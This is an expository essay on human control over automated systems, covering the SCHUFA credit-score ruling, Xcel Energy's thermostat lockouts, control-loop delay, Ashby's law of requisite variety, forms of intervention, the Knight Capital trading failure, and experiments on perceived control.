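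Some researchers conclude that organisations shouldn't use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools make considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. If the tools meet that standard, it hardly matters for the outcome whether people approve their suggestions perfunctorily. This seems sound as safety advice, but it gives up on decisional control. Under the more promising proposals, people decide some cases themselves and so stay in practice. Buijsman and colleagues would add deliberate warnings that an output may be unreliable, so that the supervisor at least knows when her choice matters.

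### When a score is already the decision

A decision that is human in name only can also affect the person it is about. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sends these scores to banks and other clients. It assumes that people will behave as others with similar characteristics have.

The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman identified as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

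Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because it had made no decision. The lender couldn't explain it either, because it had only the score. The German court that referred the case thought this would leave a gap in legal protection.

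The Court of Justice agreed. It noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a client such as the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

A loan officer may have the authority to lend but little real choice, if a score below some threshold leads to refusal almost regardless of what else she knows about the applicant. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), many lenders do refuse automatically below a threshold, which makes it difficult to say where the decision takes place.

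How strongly a lender must rely on the score is less clear. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), uses the phrase "determining role" instead, and Mondaq asks what "draws strongly" means in practice. Refusal rates alone can't show whether a lender draws strongly on the score, for the same reason that approval rates can't identify a good reviewer. A loan officer who studies every file and concludes that low scorers are bad risks may refuse as many of them as one who never opens a file.

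Scoring can still be lawful under the ruling. Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* says the ruling ended a dispute among lawyers by confirming that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle.

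Applicants can now find out more about their credit scores. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that in February 2025 the same court ruled in another case on what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA has introduced a simpler scoring model and a free account where people can look up their scores. This improves applicants' cognitive control but gives them no say in which agency the bank consults or how much weight the bank puts on the score.

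### The Colorado thermostats

Consent, one of the exceptions in Article 22, was also central to a dispute about air conditioning. On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado around 90°F (32°C), 22,000 customers of the electricity company Xcel Energy could not adjust their own thermostats. Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) explains that they had joined AC Rewards, a programme that lets the company override thermostats to relieve the grid. Customers can normally reverse the company's changes, but not in an emergency.

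Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes how Tony Talarico tried to turn up the cooling at his partner's house in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Others reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. A power outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use, and for the first time in six years customers could not override their thermostats. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, replied that the programme was voluntary. Customers agreed to give up some control in return for $100 for joining and $25 a year. Talarico said he had no idea that this could happen.

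The company had disclosed the possibility. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan utilities say their customers will control their own thermostats* quotes its website as saying that customers could opt out "at any time", but that on rare occasions they might be unable to override an event. By August 2026, an enrolment page for the programme was offering Colorado residents "complete control" and the ability to opt out of any event. The page did not mention emergencies, although Xcel Energy referred readers to another page for further questions. A customer who relied on that promise would misunderstand what she was agreeing to.

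Several organisations can affect a resident's control over her thermostat. Xcel Energy's *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* (2019 version) distinguishes voluntary events from mandatory ones. The company may call a mandatory event only when a grid coordinator declares that supply can't meet expected demand. The thermostat's manufacturer and a software supplier help carry out the events. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), an answer to regulators in South Dakota, adds that the regional grid operator can require a mandatory event. The resident's choice during a mandatory event therefore depends on a declaration by an organisation with which she has no contract.

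Even the right to opt out of voluntary events had limits. In *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), Xcel Energy told the same regulators that it would track opt-outs and might change the terms for customers who abused them. Under the Minnesota terms, it could remove people who opted out often. A household that had accepted a free thermostat and left within two years could have to pay for the device and its installation, or for its removal. These terms are not outrageous for a programme that pays people to use less power at certain hours, but some customers may have learned of them only when they tried to refuse.

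Customers often didn't know there was anything to refuse. *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), from Xcel's subsidiary Public Service Company of Colorado, includes the consultancy Guidehouse's evaluation of the programme's 2020 season. Xcel called 15 events that summer, each lasting four or six hours, and adjusted thermostats by 4°F (about 2°C). Of 220 customers who answered surveys after an event, 44% knew one had taken place. Of those who knew, 44% said they had opted out, or about 20% of the whole group. When Guidehouse sent the survey after a day with no event, 13 of 83 people believed there had been one.

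The number of people opting out might not double if everyone knew about the event. Most of those who opted out had noticed it because their home was getting warmer, so the group who knew probably included unusually many uncomfortable people. Some customers who slept through an event, or were out, may not have wanted to stop it. Around 90% of customers in the evaluation said they would probably stay in the programme.

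The lock can be defended because people can exercise real choice by giving up a later one, as they do when they put savings into an account they can't touch for a year. Also, in an emergency, one household's extra cooling uses electricity that others need. If everyone could opt out on the hottest day, the programme might fail when the grid depended on it. So consent at enrolment can be enough, provided that customers understand what they are giving up. By his own account, Talarico didn't understand this. Xcel could easily have stated the emergency rule beside the promise of control, though doing so might have put some people off. In Guidehouse's focus groups, reluctance to give up control of the thermostat was one of the main barriers to joining.

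### Whether organisations can walk away

Organisations can also lose decisional control to their suppliers. Spiekermann's principle of *ecosystem responsibility* rules out services that they can neither control nor access. Under her second principle, *willingness to renounce investment*, an organisation actively considers not investing in a system if there are ethical grounds against it. This keeps refusal among the options, as a real choice requires.

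The university that tried out an AI service on applicants' motivation letters shows both principles at work. The service returned a score for motivation and an assessment of each applicant's personality, and the university had no procedure for finding out whether either meant anything. Spiekermann suggests exploring five things with such a supplier before walking away:

- working together on the design of the algorithm
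- having a say in the selection of training data
- jointly ensuring the quality of the data
- controlling how the system's logic changes over time
- checking whether its conclusions are transparent enough

If the supplier can't offer these, the organisation should give up the partnership. As far as Spiekermann knows, the university did drop the idea.

Few customers could get all five from a large AI company. A supplier that sells one model to thousands of organisations won't let each of them choose the training data. But the university could have tested the service without the supplier's cooperation. It had thousands of letters and staff who knew how to read them, so they could have graded a few hundred and compared their grades with the service's scores. If the two differed widely, the university would have had reason enough to reject the service, though even close agreement wouldn't have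 explained how it worked.

Refusing was also easy in this case, because staff could go on reading the letters. Refusing is much harder in Spiekermann's other example. The owner of a web shop passes his customers' payments to a card company, and then learns that the company uses the purchase data for its own benefit. She cites a 2017 report in which the activist Wolfie Christl says that Visa provided data on 14 billion purchases to the data broker Oracle. An owner who sells intimate goods has good reason to care about this. Yet he can't inspect the card company's systems or negotiate its terms, and if he stops taking cards he will probably lose most of his customers.

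Taken as an absolute rule, ecosystem responsibility requires more than small organisations can manage. The principle about investment is easier to follow because it only requires them to consider refusing, but a committee can do that briefly and then sign the contract anyway. A workable version would make the demand depend on the stakes and the alternatives. The shop owner could offer bank transfers alongside cards and send the card company only the data a payment requires, while a university has less excuse for buying admissions scores it can't explain.

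Refusing an automated service also tends to get harder the longer it is used. In the first year, the admissions office can return to reading letters within a week. After five years, it may have reassigned the readers, and those who remain may be out of practice. The contract would still let the university leave, but the university would first have to rebuild its team of readers.

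## Behavioural control: acting on the system and seeing the effect

A choice about an automated system changes nothing until someone acts on it. Engineers treat action and feedback as parts of a *control loop*, the repeated cycle of sensing a state, deciding what to do, acting, and sensing the result. If the owner of the self-ordering fridge cancels the milk order but can't see whether the cancellation worked, she won't find out until tomorrow, when it is too late to cancel.

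### What feedback has to be like

Feedback is useful for control only if it is truthful, timely and tied to the person's own action.

Suppose a valve's indicator lamp is wired to the switch. When the operator presses "close", the lamp goes out whether or not the valve moves, so she gets prompt feedback, but only about the switch. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, can have the same fault. A stop button might end the conversation on the screen while jobs the agent started keep running elsewhere. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading such agents, therefore counts an emergency stop only if it stops the ongoing work. Buyers can't easily check this from documents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded emergency stops among 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, but they relied on public information and did not test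 the agents.

Accurate feedback can also mislead. Suppose someone turns up the heating just as the sun comes out. The room warms, and she concludes that the dial works, though it may be disconnected. To tell whether it works, she has to separate its effect from everything else that affects the temperature. This gets harder as more people and programs act on the same thing. It helps if the system confirms each instruction separately and then reports the resulting state.

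### How delay turns correction into error

Late feedback can make a sensible correction harmful. Suppose a wave knocks a ship 10 degrees off course, and once a minute the helmsman turns the ship back by *k* times the error his compass shows. If the compass is up to date, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the error shrinks towards zero for any *k* between 0 and 2. Above 1 the ship overshoots, but by less each time. With *k* at 0.8, the error goes from 10 degrees to 2 and then to 0.4.

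Now suppose the compass shows the heading from *d* minutes ago. The error *e* then follows

*e*(*n* + 1) = *e*(*n*) − *k* · *e*(*n* − *d*)

With *k* still at 0.8 and a delay of two minutes, the error in successive minutes is 10, 10, 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9 and 21.5 degrees. At first the helmsman does nothing, because the compass still shows the ship on course. Then he keeps correcting an error he has already removed. After ten minutes the ship is more than twice as far off course as the wave left it, and each swing is wider than the last.

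Substituting a solution of the form *e*(*n*) = λⁿ shows which values of *k* are safe. It gives λᵈ⁺¹ − λᵈ + *k* = 0, and the error dies away exactly when every root has a size below 1. With one step of delay, the equation is λ² − λ + *k* = 0. Once *k* exceeds 1/4, its roots are a complex pair whose product is *k*, so each has size √*k*, which stays below 1 until *k* reaches 1. For any delay *d*, the limit on *k* is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)).

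Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, quote a stricter condition for correction that never swings back and forth. With a delay of at least one step, *k* must not exceed *d*ᵈ/(*d* + 1)ᵈ⁺¹. The last column of the table shows the resulting values.

| Delay in steps | The error dies away for *k* between 0 and | It does so without overshooting for *k* up to |
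|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | about 0.62 | about 0.15 |

The helmsman can get a faster compass or correct more gently, but gentle correction is slower. With two minutes of delay and *k* at 0.15, the error eventually shrinks by about a third each minute, compared with by four fifths when the compass was up to date and *k* was 0.8.

The equation leaves out that he can also compensate for the delay. If he knows that the compass reading is two minutes old, he can subtract the turns he has made since then and correct only what remains. He can then steer almost as firmly as before, as long as nothing else pushes the ship. Behavioural control again depends on cognitive control here, because he has to know about the delay. People who press a button again because nothing seems to have happened fail to allow for their first press.

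### Having enough responses

Even with perfect feedback, a person may have no action available that produces the outcome they want. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), illustrated this problem with a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance determines the row of the table below. The controller sees the row and chooses a column, aiming for a cell that contains the outcome *a*.

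| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

The controller wins every time by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. A controller limited to α wins only when the disturbance is in row 2.

Ashby generalised this to any table in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If there are *r* possible disturbances and *c* possible responses, the controller can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least three different outcomes will occur. Measured logarithmically, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*, and because it is a theorem about tables, it applies whatever device is used.

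The condition about columns matters a great deal in practice. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these, since sherry suits either man and gin suits Mrs B. A stop button covers far more cases with one response, because it turns many different faults into the same outcome, a stopped machine. It is therefore very useful on a lathe, but not on an aircraft in flight, where stopping is itself a disaster.

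The slogan that only variety can destroy variety is too simple. An article titled *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that a bacterium copes with complicated surroundings with only two actions, increasing or reducing its random movement. Ashby's fuller statement subtracts any variety that the surroundings absorb by themselves, and he gives the example of a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows to almost nothing. Designers can likewise make a system tough enough that its supervisor has fewer disturbances to respond to.

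Ashby also pointed out that a controller can lack variety in the information it receives or in the responses it can make. For example, a wet windscreen can keep a driver from seeing the road, and a stuck rudder limits how a pilot can steer.

Controllers that react only to results also can't act until an error has begun. A thermostat in a water bath can't detect someone approaching with a cold flask, so it does nothing until the water has started to cool. Ashby showed that such a controller can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it gets about what is disturbing the temperature. It has to allow small errors in order to prevent large ones. That is acceptable for a water bath, but not for a system whose first error could be fatal.

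The law suggests that fast AI agents are hard to supervise. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites practitioners who find that human review breaks down at the agents' speed and scale. They want machines to absorb the variety while people set the boundaries. This seems right, but somebody still has to anticipate the disturbances well enough to give the machines suitable responses.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

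Ashby took the controller's goal as given, whereas *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing goals as part of control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Wanting the sun to rise is therefore not control, because it would rise anyway, and neither is winning a lottery once, because the winner cannot do it reliably.

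Their version of the control loop has three functions, which correspond roughly to the three kinds of control. The examples of failure in the table are theirs.

| Function | Kind of control | How a truck driver can fail at it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cognitive | The sun is in his eyes, or he has forgotten his glasses |
| Decision-making | Decisional | He meets icy road but keeps to the speed he had chosen |
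| Intervention | Behavioural | He brakes too late, or the brakes fail |

The match is imperfect. Predicting what a system will do belongs to cognitive control, but Chin and colleagues place it under decision-making, because a decision-maker needs a model of the surroundings to foresee the effects of an action. A thermostat also performs all three functions alone, so a working loop doesn't show that a person has control.

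Chin and colleagues add three requirements to the loop. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can try another route, book a later flight or give up the trip, but one who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday. Second, the system must have requisite variety. Here they distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that could warm the house in a blizzard is no help if someone has configured it never to run at full power. Third, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but whether they play the guitar at home doesn't matter.

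The second and third requirements often conflict. Drivers with more freedom can handle more kinds of trouble on the road, but they also have more ways to work against the company.

On this definition, people can have control over a machine without having control over what they care about, and vice versa. The delivery company is in control if the parcels reliably arrive, even though it never touches a steering wheel. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts that have to deal with a flood of fake evidence made with AI.

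A weakness of this definition is that people can seem to gain control by wanting less. If the fridge's owner can't cancel the milk and decides that she wanted it after all, she sets an attainable goal and achieves it. Chin and colleagues count it as a failure when someone adopts a goal that threatens higher-level goals, such as not wasting money. This excludes the milk example, but only if the owner doesn't change her higher-level goals too. For judging a particular machine, the older test of whether a person can change what it does is harder to meet by giving up on what one wanted.

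### Ways to intervene

A person can intervene in a running system in five main ways:

- **Override**: replace one of its decisions and let it carry on.
- **Pause**: suspend it so that it can resume.
- **Stop**: end its activity, so that it needs a restart.
- **Rollback**: return it to an earlier state.
- **Handover**: take control from it, or give control back.

All five depend on two conditions in the ISO/IEC specification on controllability. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The specification describes a system as out of control when it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or execute feasible instructions, which can result from something as ordinary as a lost connection.

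When a change of state fails, the specification suggests rollback. The system reverts to its original state, and the controller can try again or leave it there. But the specification warns that some side effects can't be reversed, especially in manufacturing, where a machine may already have cut the metal. Rollback also helps only if the earlier state was good.

In a handover, one controller releases the controls and another takes them over, ideally with a confirmation. This takes time and effort, and either side may be uncertain about what the other is doing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats handover as the least demanding form of effective oversight, below both spotting a system's errors and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. But the person still needs enough situation awareness to take over safely.

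Stopping has received the most legal attention. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, require certain systems to have a stop function, but others examined in *The Law of Stop* (2026) do not. Stopping is a crude form of control, though, and people hesitate to use it if restarting is slow or expensive.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should give users an option between stopping a system and leaving it alone. His main example is the emergency brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the motorway just in front of a truck, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off in advance. Occasionally they forget to switch it on again, which increases the risk of a serious accident. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it switches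 back on and signals that it is active again.

He uses *intervenability* to mean that a system supports a range of such temporary changes. He sorts these changes into six levels by the mental effort they require, mainly for planning.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system for a while | Pausing automatic parking until some children have passed |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control for a while | Driving by hand past a construction site |
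| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Lowering the car's speed through a scenic landscape |
| 4 | Changes them to see what happens | Raising an alarm threshold to test whether the alarm was needed |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act later | Reducing the garden's watering for some days |
| 6 | Influences several connected processes at once | Delaying several household appliances until there is solar power |

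Each level gives the person more possible responses, and so more variety in Ashby's sense. But the higher levels are probably of little use in an emergency, when people have the least attention to spare. The ordering is a reasonable proposal, but Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of action and did not test them.

He also distinguishes intervening from reconfiguring. Someone who turns the knob on the office coffee machine to get a weaker cup has intervened, but the next person still gets the usual strength. If almost everyone turns the knob, somebody should reconfigure the machine's default strength. Recording interventions therefore gives an organisation evidence about what is wrong with its system.

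The automatic return is the riskiest part of the idea, because a pause that runs out while the children are still behind the car is worse than a stop. Herrmann even allows a system to end an intervention if the intervention might lead to danger. This could prevent accidents, but it leaves the final decision to the machine in situations where a person has decided to overrule it.

### Knight Capital

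On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, describes a control loop that failed at every step. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

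The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new SMARS code for a scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that day. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of SMARS's eight servers. Nobody reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

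When orders for the new scheme reached the eighth server, they switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

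#### The warnings

From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Someone who did glance at one might have been reassured, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

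The second warning was harder to miss. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the software couldn't match to an order. But the monitoring tool generated no alerts and didn't display the account's limit, so staff had to know it already. When trading was heavy, the tool also fell behind and showed wrong figures. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

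The account had a limit of $2 million. At their average growth rate that morning, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed it in about a second. No person could have reacted in time, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders, although the firm had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. The people watching the monitor were responsible for preventing harm but didn't have the means to do it, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

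#### The repair

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team therefore looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading.

In one attempt at a repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, presumably because it was the obvious change and a rollback is a standard remedy. But the new code had kept Power Peg from running on those servers. Once it was gone, further orders activated Power Peg there too, and the problem got worse.

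Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that SMARS would have kept running if Knight had instructed it to stop. It was therefore probably never out of control in the ISO/IEC sense, although Knight had plainly lost control by the standard of Chin and colleagues. Being able to stop a system is of little use if nobody has decided who should stop it and when.

The SEC concluded that either a simple second check of the installation or including the e-mails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event. Both would have cost little. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. Under a policy of disconnecting first and diagnosing afterwards, Knight would have turned away customers' orders while its engineers worked. But it lost an average of about $10 million for every minute that SMARS stayed connected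 that morning.

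## Experiments on the control people feel and the control they have

People can feel in control of a machine that doesn't respond to their input, or feel helpless even with a working switch. Questionnaires measure only the feeling, called *perceived control*. Companies use them to find out whether customers will accept an automated product, so it matters how closely perceived control matches actual control.

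### Two ways to guard a radio tag

Spiekermann tested this with the radio tags that shops planned to put on goods. In her review of 71 papers on protecting shoppers' privacy, she sorted the proposals by who or what decides whether a tag answers a reader. In 82% of them, the tag answers any reader that has the right key, without notifying the owner or letting them interrupt. This explains why about 80% of the papers met none of her three requirements. In another 11%, a device such as a phone decides for the owner, which she called the Agent Scheme. In the remaining 7%, the owner decides each time, which she called the User Scheme.

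Her own version of the User Scheme works with a password, *p*. The shop's till locks every tag with it. When a reader later requests a tag's number, the tag sends back a random number, *r*. The reader feeds both *r* and *p* into a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and returns the result, *h* = Hash(*r*, *p*). The tag does the same calculation and sends its number only if the results match. The reader never transmits the password, and an eavesdropper can't reuse an old answer because *r* changes every time.

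Under the Agent Scheme, the owner specifies in advance which readers may read which tags in which situations, and her phone jams any other attempt to read them. Spiekermann expected people to feel more in control under the User Scheme, because the Agent Scheme leaves the tags on by default and relies on the phone to recognise the situation correctly. A shop could also disable the chips at the exit, but customers would then lose services such as returning goods without a receipt.

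#### A scale for perceived control

Spiekermann drafted a questionnaire to compare the schemes, with 14 questions about choice, power, information, helplessness and whether one's actions make a difference. She then defined perceived control as the belief that an electronic environment acts only in ways one has explicitly allowed. Twenty-five people ranked the questions by how well they fitted this definition, after which she dropped three and added four established questions on ease of use.

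Next, 129 people watched a film about one of the schemes and answered the 15 questions. Spiekermann used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions that people answer in similar ways. Eight questions remained, in three groups: ease of use, information and helplessness.

The questions on choice and power were dropped because they grouped differently for the two schemes. Spiekermann accepted that the scale would cover less of what control means. This is a serious loss, since it leaves no direct measure of decisional control. Ease of use is a poor substitute, because a dial can be easy to turn even if it has no effect.

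#### What people preferred

The main tests involved 540 people, 234 in Berlin and 306 from four German regions a year later. More than 80% had never heard of the technology. Each person saw a film about future shopping with one of several endings. In the Berlin films, the shop left the chips on, disabled them, or offered the User Scheme or the Agent Scheme. The later study compared only the User Scheme with leaving the chips on.

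The table shows how the 129 Berlin viewers rated the two schemes on a scale from 1 to 5. Spiekermann had also used these viewers' answers to select the questions.

| | User Scheme | Agent Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 4.09 | 3.78 |
| Feeling informed | 3.28 | 3.40 |
| Feeling helpless despite the scheme | 4.07 | 4.35 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. People felt helpless under both schemes, even though they expected both to be easy to use. But the films may have hidden a real difference. The Agent Scheme film showed a phone reporting each reading, while viewers of the User Scheme film had to infer that owners would know about a reading because they had started it themselves.

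Viewers also rated their preference on a scale from 1 (destroy the chips) to 11 (use the scheme). The averages were 4.03 for the User Scheme and 3.31 for the Agent Scheme, and again the difference was not significant. Even people who particularly liked the services averaged 5.61 and 4.44, below the midpoint of 6. Overall, 70% of participants in Berlin and 61% in the later study preferred to have the chips disabled. Spiekermann summarises this as more than 60% of over 500 participants, but the question compared disabling the chips with the scheme a person had just seen, and only 337 of the 540 participants had seen one.

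In the later study, 108 people explained why they would rather disable the chips. About 70% of them distrusted the protection, for example because someone might hack the password, and only three complained about having to manage passwords. They had some reason for distrust, because Spiekermann had also proposed a cheaper version in which the reader transmits the password itself, which an eavesdropper could pick up, though she thought this highly unlikely. Owners also can't see whether a chip is locked, so they have to keep trusting the protection, whereas they have to trust only once that a chip has been disabled.

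So the User Scheme nominally gave people more control, but they didn't feel it. They may not have noticed the control, or they may have sensibly discounted it because they couldn't check it. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Who has the last word

Spiekermann also ran two studies, with about 4,000 people in total, on systems that act on their owner's behalf. In one, 266 people, mostly under 30, read about a fridge that orders food, a car that brakes at the speed limit and a car that books its own repairs. She used their answers to build a model of why people accept such systems.

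The model explained 58% to 68% of the variation in people's intention to use the systems. An older model based only on usefulness and ease of use explained 51% to 56%. People who felt more in control liked the systems more, and people who liked them more had a stronger intention to use them. Privacy concerns had hardly any influence. She asked about buying only for the fridge, where feeling in control also had a direct effect on willingness to buy.

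These are correlations, and some people feel in control of nearly everything, so Spiekermann turned to an experiment from a year earlier that had varied how much control the systems gave their owners. It covered the same three systems and a desktop computer that adjusts its own camera. Half the participants read that the machine acts and then informs its owner, and the other half read that it only makes a suggestion and lets the owner decide. All four systems were rated by 3,675 people online and by 200 people on paper, the latter chosen by a market research agency to resemble the German population. The table gives their average ratings of felt control on a scale from 1 to 5.

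| System | Online, machine decides | Online, person decides | Paper, machine decides | Paper, person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 2.88 | 3.09 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Desktop computer | 2.76 | 2.88 | 3.15 | 3.29 |
| Speed control | 2.25 | 2.92 | 2.58 | 3.45 |
| Car repairs | 2.61 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

People clearly noticed when a car took over the braking, but the paper group felt practically the same control over a fridge that orders food by itself as over one that asks first. A small difference in felt control could easily go undetected in a group of 200, although the change in who decides was not small.

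The paper group also felt more in control overall. Its rating for the fridge that acts alone was about as high as the online group's rating for the fridge that asks. The online group were mostly well-educated men who had volunteered, many probably after reading about the survey in a newspaper or on an IT news site. A manufacturer could therefore get a higher control rating for the same fridge by surveying different people.

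Having the final decision made little difference to whether people said they would use the systems. In the online group, it accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much control people felt they had over the braking car, but less than 1% of the variation in intention to use any of the systems. With thousands of participants, even effects this small are statistically significant.

Surveys built on imagined scenarios let researchers compare designs before anyone builds them, change a single sentence between versions, and avoid prototypes that break down. But participants don't use the controls, so the results can't show whether the controls would work. Stated intentions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Spiekermann cites an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, so intentions account for only about 28% of the variation in behaviour. Preferences also change with use. Pilots,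 for example, came to prefer automation once they were used to it.

### Choosing without controlling

Getting to choose something may make people feel more control than they have. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described the *illusion of control*, in which people overestimate their influence over an outcome. Someone who picks her own lottery numbers may feel luckier than someone whose numbers came from a machine, although their chances are equal.

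Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, tested whether choosing is enough to produce this feeling. They told 63 Canadian students they would have to proofread medical manuscripts for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on which of two envelopes came up. One group chose between envelopes with different times, without knowing which was which. Another group also chose, but read on a sign that both envelopes held the same time. For a third group, a coin toss selected one of two identical times.

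Students who chose between different times felt more control and responsibility than the others. Those who chose between identical times did not feel significantly more control than those who left the choice to the coin. In a repeat with 244 students and a different dull task, another group watched a spinner select between different times. Again, only those who chose between different times reported more control. Telling students their time before they gave their ratings made no significant difference.

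The evidence that an empty choice has no effect is weaker than it looks. Langlois and colleagues tested whether students with an empty choice and those with no choice felt equally in control, and the result was inconclusive. The sign also matters a great deal, because students learned from it that their choice was empty. A website with two buttons that lead to the same tracking has no such sign. Langlois and colleagues ask what people would have felt if they hadn't known.

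They conclude that people feel control when their choice really affects the outcome. That is true in one sense, since a different envelope would have meant a different time. But the students couldn't tell the envelopes apart, so their chance of the short task was one half, the same as with the spinner. They felt more control but were no better able to get what they wanted. A real choice requires enough information to tell the options apart, so by that standard their feeling of control looks very much like Langer's illusion.

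### When control makes people less careful

A mistaken feeling of control can also change what people do. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2010) gave students at a North American university control over whether to publish personal information, but none over who would see or use it afterwards. The researchers expected control over publication to distract people from their lack of control over the information's later access and use.

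In one experiment, 61 students could fill in a profile for a planned university networking site. They answered 84% of the questions on average when they expected the site to publish the profile automatically, and 71% when they expected a researcher to publish it. The difference was only weakly significant, and the students may simply have distrusted the researcher.

To remove that problem, the researchers told some students in a second group of 132 that the site would publish only half of the profiles, picked at random. Although this halved the risk of revealing sensitive details, only 31% of these students gave a phone number, compared with 63% of those whose profiles were certain to appear. They didn't skip the most time-consuming questions more often, which counts against the explanation that a profile that might never appear seemed less worth the effort.

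In the last experiment, 169 students could answer ten questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, for publication in a research bulletin. The table shows how their behaviour changed with the way they gave permission. They rated control from 1 to 4 and concern about privacy from 1 to 7. (The researchers coded "I don't know" as 5 on the control question, so some of those averages may be too high.)

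| How students gave permission | Questions answered | Felt control | Privacy concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| By answering | 60.6% | 1.39 | 5.70 |
| Ticking a box for each answer they would publish | 96.1% | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| Ticking a box for each answer they would not publish | 96.0% | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Ticking one box for all answers | 84.4% | 2.62 | 4.87 |
| Ticking one box for all answers, and others for age, sex and country | 83.3% | 2.97 | 3.88 |

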